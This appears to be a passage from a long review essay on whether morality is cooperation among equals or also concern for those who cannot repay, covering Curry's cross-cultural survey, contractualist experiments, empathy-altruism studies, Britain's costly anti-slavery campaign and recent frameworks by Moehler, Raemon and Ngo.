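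The theory also predicts that care and purity are not separate parts of morality, whereas a rival theory, moral foundations theory, lists both among its five basic moral concerns. Curry and colleagues think that "care" combines help for relatives, friends and strangers, which have different origins, and that purity has no clear connection with cooperation.

### The survey of 60 societies

The 2019 study tested whether people everywhere consider these seven kinds of behaviour good. Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of hundreds of societies. They chose an existing sample of 60 societies from six world regions. Each had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and could speak the language. The sample was also meant to limit how many societies had inherited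 or borrowed the same customs from one another.

They collected passages that the archive had indexed under ethics or norms, then searched for more using keywords. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of them read every paragraph and looked for signs that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. They found relevant material in 1,426 paragraphs, and a third person who did not know the hypothesis then coded those paragraphs independently.

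The two sets of codes agreed on 87 per cent of decisions. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.58 overall, but ranged from 0.75 for property to only 0.14 for fairness. The three coders then discussed their differences until they agreed on everything. The final data came from 761 paragraphs and contained 962 moral judgements:

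| Behaviour | Passages calling it good | Passages calling it bad | Societies where it was called good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 47 of 60 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 of 60 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 of 60 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 of 60 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 of 60 |
| Dividing disputed goods | 17 | 0 | 9 of 60 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 of 60 |

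The behaviour was considered good in 961 of the 962 cases. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of his victims. Seven other passages say that the Chuuk value respect for property. Curry and colleagues suggest that a display of dominance had outweighed that value. Their theory allows for such conflicts, since it predicts that people will condemn one form of cooperation only when it interferes with a more important one, as when thieves work loyally together to rob a bank.

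On average, the researchers found 4.4 of the seven values in each society, and they found fairness in only nine societies. These data do not fully support Curry's conclusion, as quoted by the World Economic Forum (2019), that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". The researchers reasonably point out that ethnographers may not have recorded every value people held. They found more values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, which supports this explanation. But a missing record is not evidence that people held the value. The study also could not measure how strongly people held each value, or whether some members of a society rejected it.

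A more serious limitation is that the coders didn't ask who benefited. They counted obedience to anyone higher in a hierarchy as respect, and Curry and colleagues mention that societies differed in what people could own, which in some included other people. Praise for an obedient slave would therefore have counted in favour of the theory, and so would condemnation of someone who "stole" a slave by helping him escape. So the survey cannot distinguish rules that leave everyone better off from the pact in which two clans enslaved a third people.

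Agreement about fairness was low because the third coder had counted general sharing as fairness in many cases where the other two had not. Curry and colleagues say that the passages often praised sharing and generosity without making clear whether the recipients were relatives, friends or people in general, so they left these passages out. This was sensible for a test of seven separate categories, but concern for those who can't repay would be most likely to appear in generosity towards people in general.

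### What the commentators said

*Current Anthropology* published four commentaries with the study. The most enthusiastic was by the economist Herbert Gintis, who connected the results with his own theory that lethal weapons made early human groups more equal, because any man could kill any other in his sleep. On this theory, leaders then had to persuade people instead of dominating them. Like Hobbes's argument from equality, the theory doesn't cover babies, who can't kill anyone.

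The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that defending the theory requires showing that people moralise only cooperation, and he thinks they clearly moralise other things too. People care about what happens to the dead, and they are outraged by a man who has sex with a pig, but not because he is a bad cooperator. Bloom also asked why people consider cooperation a duty instead of just liking it, as they like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any idea of right and wrong, so the need to cooperate does not seem enough to produce morality.

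Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also psychologists, pointed to rules that seem to make people worse off. They said India's ban on killing cows had led to overgrazing and hunger. Laws against selling kidneys prevent exchanges that both sides want, and Smith and Kurzban thought these laws were motivated mainly by a belief that the human body is sacred. The philosopher David Wong repeated his view that morality also guides people towards a worthwhile life. His example was the Confucian appreciation of ritual, which people value partly for its beauty.

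Curry and colleagues replied that many of these rules may concern cooperation. They suggested treating sexual morality as cooperation about sex. Infidelity, for instance, breaks an agreement between partners, and monogamy reduces conflict by sharing out mates more equally. People might despise bestiality because it suggests that a man can't attract a mate. Rules about corpses could protect public health. Indians may refuse to kill cows because they regard them as family, symbols of their group, signs of wealth, or animals that deserve gratitude for what they provide.

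Some of these suggestions are plausible, particularly the one about infidelity. The explanation of bestiality is much weaker, because it leaves out any concern for the pig, and people aren't usually morally outraged when a man fails to find a partner. Gratitude might protect a cow that gives milk, but it would not protect a stray dog, which gives nothing.

Curry and colleagues also accept that moral rules sometimes do harm, especially when people apply them to new problems such as organ transplants. They describe the few people who reject one of the seven values, such as anarchists who dislike deference, as outliers. Each reply may be right, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because a rule that helps people cooperate supports it and any other rule may be a by-product. The theory would be easier to test if researchers said in advance which rules could not be by-products of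 cooperation.

They are more definite about harm, predicting that people will condemn harm that undermines cooperation, such as an unprovoked assault, approve of harm that supports it, such as punishment, and consider harm in pure competition morally neutral. The man who torments the stray dog fits none of these cases, since he is neither cooperating nor competing with the dog. If people condemn him anyway, the theory needs another explanation, perhaps that his cruelty makes him look like a dangerous partner.

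### From 60 societies to 256

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to the 196 remaining societies in the archive, using a computer because reading thousands of paragraphs by hand is slow. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values and counted how often those words appeared in descriptions of each society's morality. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and ways of getting food. They report that a comparison with the earlier hand-coding validated the new method.

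The larger survey makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual. But counting words is a cruder way to find out what people approve of than reading an ethnographer's account, because "they pay their debts" and "they laugh at men who pay their debts" contain many of the same words. Checking the program against the hand-coding can show whether it finds the same seven values that human readers found, but not whether those readers missed an eighth, because they weren't looking for one.

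### What the surveys were able to find

Both surveys tested whether people call cooperative behaviour good, but not whether everything people call good is cooperative. It does not follow from their results that people call only cooperative behaviour good.

This affected the evidence in Curry and colleagues' 2019 study, whose supplement lists search terms such as "kinship", "betray", "revenge", "coward", "obey" and "thief". The paragraphs indexed under ethics and norms could have contained anything, but the coders recorded only the seven behaviours. These paragraphs also contained rules about honesty, laziness, hospitality, chastity, purity and what gods and ancestors expect. Curry and colleagues left it to later research to determine whether cooperation explains these rules. The survey gives some support to the origin claim, because its results are what one would expect if morality arose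 to help people cooperate. But it barely tests the content claim, that morality requires nothing beyond cooperation.

A better test would start with whatever people condemn and sort it into categories afterwards. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* does this with traditional lists of acts said to bring divine punishment, on the grounds that existing theories may not cover everything non-Western societies consider moral. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, from 2025, examines dilemmas from people's own lives, such as whether someone's feelings about a divorce are appropriate or how housemates should split the rent. The most common dilemmas concerned what people owe to those they have a relationship with. This fits Curry's emphasis on family and friends, but people can also feel obliged to a dying parent who will never repay them.

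Some philosophers object that a definition of morality can settle the question before anyone collects data. In *Decolonizing the Demarcation of the Ethical*, Miller gives the example of Sally, whose house will flood unless she destroys a beaver dam. Whether she may destroy it seems to be a moral question. Miller argues that cooperation requires consent, which beavers can't give. If all moral problems are problems of cooperation, then Sally has no moral problem, or has one only because of how the dam affects other people. On the same view, an animal's suffering could not itself be a moral reason to stop eating meat.

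A theorist can reply that such questions are not moral, but Miller thinks this leaves out too much of morality. The theorist can instead look for an indirect connection with human cooperation, as Curry and colleagues do in their reply about cows. Miller thinks this approach risks being ad hoc. He would replace cooperation with harmony, an idea from Native American thought that allows people to give moral consideration to animals, plants and ecosystems.

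Miller also says that someone who hands over his family's land at gunpoint is not cooperating, because he has not really consented. Curry's theory can count a similar surrender to a bully as cooperation, and therefore as a moral solution, if it prevents a fight. Miller's definition is closer to ordinary usage, but unlike Curry's, it makes cooperation depend on a moral distinction between consent and coercion, which a full account of morality would have to explain.

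A theorist may define "morality" as cooperation to keep a research project manageable, but then it is trivially true that cooperation explains morality. People who worry about the beavers will need another word for their concern.

### What the parties would have agreed to

The psychologist Sydney Levine studies how individuals make moral judgements, including about when to break a rule. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes virtual bargaining, in which someone imagines what everyone affected would agree to if they could discuss the matter. Suppose a farmer's barn is on fire and he takes his neighbour's buckets without asking. This breaks the rule against taking other people's property. But the neighbour would lose very little and might need the same favour one day, so she would surely have agreed, and most people would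 excuse him.

People can also ask what would happen if everybody felt free to do the same, which Levine and colleagues call universalization. One household that waters its garden during a drought does little damage, but the well would run dry if every household did so. Often people follow a rule, which takes the least effort. Levine and colleagues cite evidence from cognitive science that people use several of these methods to approximate an ideal bargain, and they propose designing AI systems to do the same.

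In one version of their proposal, the best method is the one with the highest expected Nash product of everyone's gains, minus a penalty for the effort the method takes. Suppose following a rule takes no effort and gives two people a gain of 2 each, for a product of 4. Imagining a bargain would lead to an arrangement that gives them 3 each, for a product of 9. Imagining the bargain is worthwhile only if more than 4 remains after the penalty, so a penalty of 3 is acceptable but a penalty of 6 is not.

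This account explains well why people make sensible exceptions to rules and why they don't reason from first principles about everyday acts such as borrowing a bucket. It is less clear how it applies when someone affected has nothing to offer. Levine and colleagues define a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents freely enter because each does better than she would with her best alternative. No such contract would protect the stray dog. If people condemn the man who torments it, they are either using another method or imagining a bargain in which he already cares about the dog.

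### Choosing the best compromise

Moore and colleagues tested people's intuitions about compromise more directly, comparing the Nash product with the utilitarian sum, which adds up the parties' gains. Adults in the United States imagined that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals. Each proposal affected three groups of equal size, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit or adding years to people's lives. The participants had to choose the "best compromise".

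In one of the problems, one proposal would save two groups 101 dollars each per visit and the third group 1 dollar. Another would save every group 51 dollars. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. Choosing by the sum and choosing by the product usually lead to the same proposal. They disagreed in only 0.8 per cent of the scenarios in which every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, and in about 17 per cent of those with random benefits from 1 to 101.

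Some participants saw only the numbers. Others saw an area chart, which made the sum visible, or a three-dimensional chart in which each proposal was a box whose volume represented the product, or both charts. There were 102 people in each of the four conditions. Where the two methods disagreed, these were the results for the people who saw only the area chart and those who saw no chart:

| | Chose the larger product | Chose the larger sum |
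|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 of 216 answers (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| No chart | 116 of 216 answers (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |

People preferred the proposal with the larger product even when looking at a chart designed to show the sum. The result without a chart is less reliable. In control cases where both methods favoured the same proposal, people without a chart chose it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with about a third expected from random guessing, so many of them were probably struggling with the numbers.

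Participants also preferred the Nash product to Rawls's rule of making the worst-off group as well off as possible. The two rules can lead to different choices when a small loss for the worst-off brings large gains for others. If one proposal gives three groups 30, 100 and 100 and another gives them 40 each, the first has the higher Nash product, but the second is better under Rawls's rule.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have contractualist intuitions, though they doubt that anyone multiplies the numbers in their head. But a utilitarian could make the same choices. The option with the largest product of benefits also has the largest sum of their logarithms, so someone who added up everyone's welfare would choose it if she measured welfare by the logarithm of money, which makes each extra dollar matter less than the one before. The experiment shows that people dislike leaving one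 group with almost nothing, but not that they dislike it because that group would refuse to agree.

All the groups could bargain, and none had a stronger position. They were the same size and had the same disagreement point. The participants were also judging other people's affairs, and people with something at stake may judge differently. Smith and Kurzban illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which one player had done three times as much work as another. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer.

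The task would better test the coordination account if one group could save more than the other without an agreement. Suppose group A would save 50 dollars a visit on its own, and group B would save nothing. One proposal saves A 90 dollars and B 20, and another saves A 60 and B 50. Nash's rule multiplies the two groups' gains over what they would save without an agreement, so it favours the first proposal, by 800 (40 × 20) to 500 (10 × 50). A participant who ignored A's advantage would multiply the full amounts and favour the second, by 3,000 to 1,800. If A could save 90 dollars alone, it would have no reason to agree to either proposal, and anyone who still chose the second would not be judging by what self-interested parties would accept.

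## Evidence of concern for those who cannot repay, 1981 to 2026

The people who chose a compromise for the imaginary health department did not have to give anything up. People may approve of helping a group that has nothing to offer and still refuse to make a sacrifice for it. A better test of concern for others as an end in itself is whether people help when helping is painful and they could easily leave.

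### Changing places with Elaine

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson designed a test of this kind. Someone who helps a person in pain may want that person to feel better, or may only want to stop being upset by the sight. Walking away achieves only the second aim. People who help mainly to calm themselves should therefore help less often when they can leave.

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues describe an experiment with 44 women students. Each watched what she thought was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks during a memory task. The video was a recording of an actress, who appeared to be suffering and said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made shocks especially hard for her. The experimenter then asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

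Half the observers knew they could leave after two of the ten trials, while the others would have to watch to the end. Each had also read a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either like her own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for someone similar. These are the numbers who offered to take the shocks:

| | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
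|---|---|---|
| Observer could leave | 2 of 11 (18%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Observer had to keep watching | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

When Elaine seemed different from the participants, the chance to leave cut the number who helped by more than half, as one would expect if people helped to relieve their own distress. When she seemed similar, it had no such effect. A second experiment used a dummy pill to change people's feelings more directly. Participants who blamed the pill for their warm feelings noticed mainly their distress, and 33 per cent of them helped when they could leave, compared with 75 per cent when they couldn't. Those who blamed the pill for their distress noticed mainly sympathy, and 83 per cent of them helped when they could leave, compared with 58 per cent when they couldn't.

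The groups were small, but In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments have used this design and that people with little empathic concern consistently help less when escape is easy. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) defend the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathy produces a desire whose ultimate goal is the other person's benefit.

These results support the hypothesis, but they are less encouraging about how people treat the powerless. Elaine was in just as much pain when she seemed different from the participants, yet nine of the eleven women who could leave her to suffer did so.

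### Guilt, memory and oneness

A woman who leaves the room may expect to keep thinking about Elaine all evening, so leaving might not bring the relief she wants. Later experimenters therefore varied how easily people expected to forget the victim. Those who felt empathy tended to help even when they expected to forget. Batson's group and others also tested whether people help to avoid disapproval, guilt, shame or sadness, or to share the victim's joy, and argued that none of these motives explained the results.

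In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues objected that this work eliminated selfish motives one at a time, in different situations. Ruling out guilt in one experiment does not rule it out in the next, which tested for sadness. They also proposed another motive, a feeling they called oneness. People who take someone's perspective may come to see part of themselves in that person, so that helping her is partly a way of helping themselves.

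In the first study by Cialdini and colleagues, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. The students chose among seven levels of help, including doing nothing, giving the person an apartment guide and hosting them for a week. They also rated their sadness, distress, empathic concern and oneness. Across three studies, empathic concern no longer predicted helping once the researchers accounted for oneness.

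But nobody in that first study had to take in a guest. When two feelings usually occur together, a statistical analysis may also show a stronger effect for whichever one the questionnaire measures better. Batson replied the same year with experiments in which merging of self and other did not explain the extra help that empathy produced.

The idea itself also has a problem. If an observer literally regarded Elaine as part of herself, taking the shocks would only move the pain from one part of herself to another. Cialdini and colleagues say they mean that people's identities merge, not that people confuse their bodies. But then the observer knows that she will feel the shocks and Elaine won't. Seeing herself in Elaine may explain why she cares, but it doesn't show that she cares only about herself.

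The experiments suggest that people probably do have concern for others as an end in itself, but this concern can conflict with moral rules as well as support them. In a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues, participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. A third of those asked to stay objective moved her ahead, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. The other children were as helpless as Sheri, but no one had asked the participants to imagine their feelings.

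### Giving a kidney to a stranger

Taking Elaine's shocks would have meant a few unpleasant minutes. People who donate a kidney to a stranger undergo major surgery, take weeks to recover and accept a small risk of death, often without knowing who will receive the organ.

*Neural and Cognitive Characteristics of Extraordinary Altruists* (Marsh et al., 2014) compared 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 20 people who had not. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, which responded more strongly to frightened faces. *Social Discounting and Distance Perceptions in Costly Altruism* (Vekaria et al., 2017) studied how much money people would give up for others. Most people give up much less for a stranger than for a friend, but the kidney donors' generosity declined less with social distance.

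A 2018 study by Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues gives some support to the idea of oneness. It found that kidney donors' brains responded to a stranger's pain and to their own in unusually similar ways. As with Elaine, though, donors still distinguish themselves from the person they help, since they know the kidney will come from their own body.

All these studies tested people who had already donated, so they can't show that the differences caused the decision to donate. Donors may also enjoy admiration or a better opinion of themselves, but a person who wanted only those things could get them much more easily. The donors are good evidence that some people care about strangers for the strangers' own sake.

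Kidney donations to strangers are weaker evidence about moral rules, because hardly anyone blames people for keeping both kidneys. This fits Harman's view that people settle on a weak duty to help. The few hundred Americans who donate to strangers each year do far more than that duty requires, but their donations have not strengthened it.

### Buchanan and Powell on animals and distant strangers

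Some rules protect those who cannot repay. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that these rules do not fit a common evolutionary explanation of morality. According to that explanation, early human groups competed, and those whose members cooperated tended to win. Selection should then have produced loyalty to one's own group and indifference or hostility to outsiders, except when they were useful or dangerous.

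Over the last three centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, recognised human rights that do not depend on nationality, and passed laws against cruelty to animals. If trade has enlarged the cooperating group, that might explain better treatment of foreign merchants, but not concern for laboratory rats, which are not trading partners. Buchanan and Powell think moral concern has changed in kind, because people now grant moral standing to beings regardless of whether those beings can help or harm them.

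Their own explanation is that human moral psychology is flexible. People who face disease, raids and scarcity draw a narrow boundary around their group. When life is safer, they can examine their rules and ask whether the boundary makes sense.

One reply is that kindness to the powerless improves a person's reputation. It may, but observers need a reason to be impressed. The best reason is that such kindness is a sign of real concern for others, which will also be present when nobody is watching. It would not be a sign of that concern if nobody had it. So the reply works best if some people do value the welfare of others for its own sake, even if other people imitate them.

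Concern for outsiders may also be a by-product of sympathy that evolved for babies and allies. That is plausible for puppies, which have large eyes and cry when hurt, but less so for lobsters and octopuses. The United Kingdom included both in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 after a review of evidence that they can feel pain. People seem to have reached that decision by reasoning, though the reasoning may have started from sympathy. Either way, the content claim can't explain a rule that protects lobsters from pain, because the rule doesn't solve a problem between humans and lobsters.

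The third reply is that rich societies can afford such rules because they cost little. There is much truth in this. The British act mainly requires the government to consider animals' welfare when it makes policy, and many people who would be horrified to see Astrid use her cat as a dartboard buy the cheapest chicken available. To answer this reply, we need a case where protecting outsiders was expensive.

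### What Britain paid to suppress the slave trade

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade from 1807 to 1867 the most expensive international moral action in modern history. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, freed Britain's own slaves in the 1830s, and spent decades bribing and coercing other countries to stop. About 5,000 British people died in the effort, mainly from disease.

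Kaufmann and Pape estimate the average annual cost for 1808–67 as follows:

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
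| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95 per cent, which differs from the published total by the figure for exports to West Africa. That figure may overlap with the line for the slave trade. On the published total, Britain gave up slightly more than a year's income over sixty years. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996.

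Government spending on the campaign and on compensation came to only 0.14 per cent a year. Most of the rest was income that people could have earned if the trade had continued. Lost profits from slavery count as a sacrifice here because the question is whether self-interest explains the policy.

### Interest, rivalry and coalition politics

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that sugar slavery was already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape consider this discredited because sugar production reached a record in 1805. Britain's share of world production then fell to 15 per cent by 1850.

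Britain might have wanted to deprive its competitors of slaves after giving up its own, although by the late 1830s this would mainly have made tropical goods more expensive for British consumers. The planters would have gained, but they no longer had political influence. The British also anticipated at least some of the costs of abolition. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports. In 1833, Parliament knew that compensating the owners would probably require a tax rise of 4 per cent for ten years.

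France and the United States suspected that Britain was using the patrols to control the seas. Rivalry explains the first few years, when Britain was at war with most of the slave-trading nations and would have attacked their ships anyway. But after 1814 the campaign mostly made Britain's position worse. It contributed to a breach with France and a war scare with the United States, and the naval bases in West Africa had almost no other use at the time.

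Coalition politics explains much more. Committed abolitionists, known as the Saints, had only about thirty seats in the House of Commons before 1807. The Tory elite accepted abolition partly because it was a popular reform that left their power at home intact. After Parliament extended the vote in 1832, Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. The gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than that, so neither could safely ignore them. In 1841 a government fell when it proposed to let in slave-grown sugar on equal terms.

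This explains how a minority got its way, but not why so many voters cared about slaves in Brazil. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that support for the patrols was mainly ideological. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, similarly credits people who believed the trade violated human rights and were willing to sacrifice a great deal to end it.

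Kaufmann and Pape accept that the abolitionists were sincere but doubt that concern for Africans was their strongest motive. Many feared that God would punish England for slavery. In 1807, with the country at war, the abolitionist James Stephen told readers to "look to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of his wrath". A person who opposes slavery only to save England from divine punishment has instrumental concern for the slaves. Dissenters also had a political reason to oppose the planters, whom they saw as allies of the Anglican establishment that restricted Dissenters' rights.

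But fear of punishment doesn't explain why people thought slavery was a sin in the first place. Dissenters believed Africans were God's children and capable of reason, so enslaving them was wrong whatever it did for England. Some probably pitied the slaves and others acted from duty, and neither motive is selfish.

The national cost also makes individual sacrifices look larger than they were. A man who signed a petition did not raise the price of his own sugar, because one signature made almost no difference. People who stopped buying slave-grown sugar gave up more. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson put their number at about 300,000 in the early 1790s. In 1846 Parliament removed the duties that protected sugar grown by free workers. Sugar became cheaper, and the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose.

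The slaves had some power. A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped discredit the planters, and abolitionists warned of civil war in the colonies. Fear of revolt gave Britain a selfish reason to free its own slaves, but hardly a reason to fight Brazil over the slave trade in 1850. Bargaining power still affected the terms of emancipation. Slave owners received 20 million pounds, and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

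### Whether the first "ought" came from parental care

Concern for the powerless may be older than bargaining. Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart propose in *Social interdependencies* (2026) that the first feeling of "ought" arose in animals that cared for their young, and that it later evolved to support cooperation between adults.

They define morality minimally, as a felt obligation that shows in behaviour as a motivation to help. They use "normativity" to mean having expectations of others and reacting badly when others violate them. A bird that leaves the nest to look for food must be motivated to return even when it can't hear its chicks. Parents and young disagree about how much care is enough, and young animals may throw tantrums during weaning. Adult marmosets, which are small monkeys, keep giving their young food that is hard to extract from a puzzle but stop sharing the same food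 when it is easy to get.

Bonds between adults came next, first among relatives and then among mates and friends. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that oxytocin and related hormones help regulate both parental care and adult bonds. In wild chimpanzees, oxytocin rises after grooming with a bonded partner but not after grooming with another group member. Primates also seem more inclined to return favours that involve grooming. In one review, they returned favours in about 73 per cent of the studies that involved grooming and 38 per cent of those that involved exchanging tokens, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

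Shared hormones are weak evidence about where obligation began. Van Schaik and colleagues say that these hormones originally regulated the body's water balance, and nobody concludes that morality began with water regulation. Parental care is also much older than friendship in many lineages, so the question is whether it already involved an "ought". A reed warbler works itself to exhaustion feeding a cuckoo chick that has killed the warbler's own young. The warbler is clearly motivated, but it may feel no more obliged to feed the chick than to eat.

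Wrage (2022) sets a somewhat higher standard in *Caring animals and care ethics*. She holds that an animal can care morally without examining its reasons, but must respond emotionally to another's needs and intend to meet them. She draws on care ethics, a theory that treats caring relationships as the root of morality, and quotes Annette Baier's claim that family ties create obligations "more self-evident than any obligation to keep contracts".

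Researchers could test whether care or cooperation came first by studying species that have only one of them. If care came first, animals that raise their young but otherwise live alone should show signs of obligation and expectation towards their offspring. If cooperation came first, these signs should appear only in species whose adults depend on one another. Van Schaik and colleagues also predict that species with more varied infant care will have a wider range of obligations between adults. This would be a useful test if researchers compared species whose groups are equally cooperative.

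One of their own examples may count against them. Male cleaner fish punish females that bite the larger fish they are supposed to be cleaning, which looks like a reaction to a broken expectation. But cleaner fish release their eggs into open water and do not look after them. Either the expectation arose without parental care, or punishment alone does not show that an animal has an expectation.

If care came first, the oldest obligations were to creatures that could not bargain. That would be awkward for the idea that morality began as an agreement, but less so for Curry's theory, which counts care for relatives as cooperation. Care for relatives alone would also leave most of the powerless unprotected. When a male tries to kill an infant, other members of a primate group often protest, perhaps because their own young could be next. But van Schaik and colleagues know of no reports of group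 members reacting when another female abuses an infant.

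## Accounts that join coordination with concern for others, 2017 to 2026

If people care about the powerless for their own sake and also need rules for living with rivals, a theory of morality may need to account for both. Scanlon limited his theory to part of morality, which left room for the rest. Since 2017, several writers have tried to explain how the parts fit together, and some have tried to reduce one to the other.

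### Coalitions and what their members earn

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, gives coordination a larger role than concern for others in his 2017 essay *Coalition Dynamics as Morality*. He thinks everyone would ideally belong to one team and pursue a combined goal. But other people can easily exploit a pure altruist who values everyone equally, so Demski recommends treating people in a way that gives them a reason to join one's coalition. Members then count according to what they contribute.

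One formula he mentions, the Shapley value, gives each member the average of what she adds to the group across every order in which the members could have joined. Suppose Ann and Ben each catch 2 fish alone and 10 together, while Cara catches nothing and helps nobody else catch more. Ann adds 2 if she joins before Ben and 8 if she joins after him, so her share is 5, and so is Ben's. Cara adds nothing in any order, so she gets nothing.

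Demski doubts that this or any other formula is exactly right, and he thinks people should trust one another slightly more than the evidence justifies. If two people each cooperate with a probability 0.001 higher than the other's, and both start at one half, they reach certainty after 500 adjustments. Two able partners can build trust this way at little risk, but it does little for Cara, who cannot cooperate in return.

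### Two levels for people who share few values

Michael Moehler divides morality into two levels according to how much people agree on. Summarizing his book *Minimal Morality* (2018), Moehler (2019) explains that the theory is meant for societies that include liberals, people with illiberal ideals and people with no moral ideals. The first level is traditional morality, which *Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities* (2019) describes as a rich set of practices, motives and shared values. The second level applies when those values cannot settle a dispute and the parties are ready to fight. Moehler relies on prudence alone only at this second level. He had argued in *The scope of instrumental morality* (2013) that purely instrumental morality has a limited scope.

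Moehler's second-level principle lets people pursue their interests only if their opponents start from a minimum standard of living, where the disputed goods allow it, and can then gain more in proportion to their bargaining power. Suppose A and B dispute 100 pounds. If they fight, A ends up with 40 and B with 20, and they destroy the other 40. Nash's rule gives A 60 and B 40. If the minimum standard of living is 30, Moehler's principle treats B as though he had 30 to fall back on, so A gets 55 and B gets 45.

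Moehler argues that A should accept 55 because people without enough to live on have reason to turn to violence, and like Hobbes he assumes that the weakest can kill the strongest. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, reconstruct his argument as a game in which the parties choose among three rules: everything for one, everything for the other, or Moehler's principle. If they choose different rules, they fight. With the figures above, either party would rather fight than accept nothing, so Moehler's principle is the only one of the three that both prefer to fighting. But a fourth rule, 60 for A and 40 for B, would also keep the peace. It leaves B above the minimum and gives A more. Messina and Wiens conclude that Moehler's argument needs assumptions beyond the standard idea of rationality.

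The argument is weakest for those who most need protection. If A can take all 100 pounds without risk, he has no prudential reason to leave B with 30. In *The Weak Principle of Universalization and the Vulnerable*, Cooper (2019) examines whether the principle can protect animals, people with little bargaining power and people made worse off by past injustices. He also considers indivisible goods. If A and B both need the only dose of a drug, for example, no division gives each of them the minimum.

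Moehler can leave protecting animals to the first level, where people may care about them for their own sake. That works while people agree. If half the population stops believing that cruelty to dogs is wrong, and people disagree bitterly enough, the dispute moves to the second level. Dogs cannot bargain there, though people who love them can.

### Three groups and three attitudes

In 2020 a blogger who writes as Raemon made a table of four harms (lying, stealing, killing and torturing to death) and three groups of victims (one's own people, outsiders with whom one could trade, and the powerless). He had been used to ranking the harms in that order, from least to most serious, without asking who the victim was. He came to think that this mixed the question of how badly an act damages people's ability to work together with the question of how bad it is for the victim.

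Raemon thinks societies mostly have to deal with the three groups in order. A tribe whose members constantly betray one another has nothing to spare for anyone else. Once its members stop, they may notice that trading with the neighbours is more profitable than stealing their sheep. A powerful empire might later free its slaves even though slavery is profitable, because its people no longer want to live that way.

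Concern for others does not always come after security and trade. Parents looked after helpless babies long before anyone traded, and Britain banned its slave trade during a war with France. The proposed order is still partly right, since people who are starving or under siege have little to give away.

One reader of Raemon's essay proposed calling the two aspects do-gooding and coordination. Do-gooding means seeing some possible worlds as better than others and steering towards the better ones. Coordination means recognising that other people are also steering, often in different directions, and finding ways for everyone's efforts to add up instead of cancelling out. On this view, neither is just a detail of how to carry out the other.

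Richard Ngo, who writes about AI and philosophy, proposed three parts in 2022 and matched each to a difference in capability:

| Attitude | Whom it suits | What it values |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Those much less capable, such as infants, animals and future people | Their welfare, as the person who cares understands it |
| Cooperation | Those about equally capable | Their ability to achieve their own goals |
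| Deference | Trustworthy people or groups who are much more capable | Doing what they ask |

Ngo argues that many disputes in ethics arise because people treat care, cooperation and deference as rivals. Someone who relies only on care when dealing with equals will soon quarrel with them, because they have other aims, disagree with him about what is good for them and can't be sure of his motives. Cooperation and deference are vulnerable because others can exploit them, as cult leaders do with deference.

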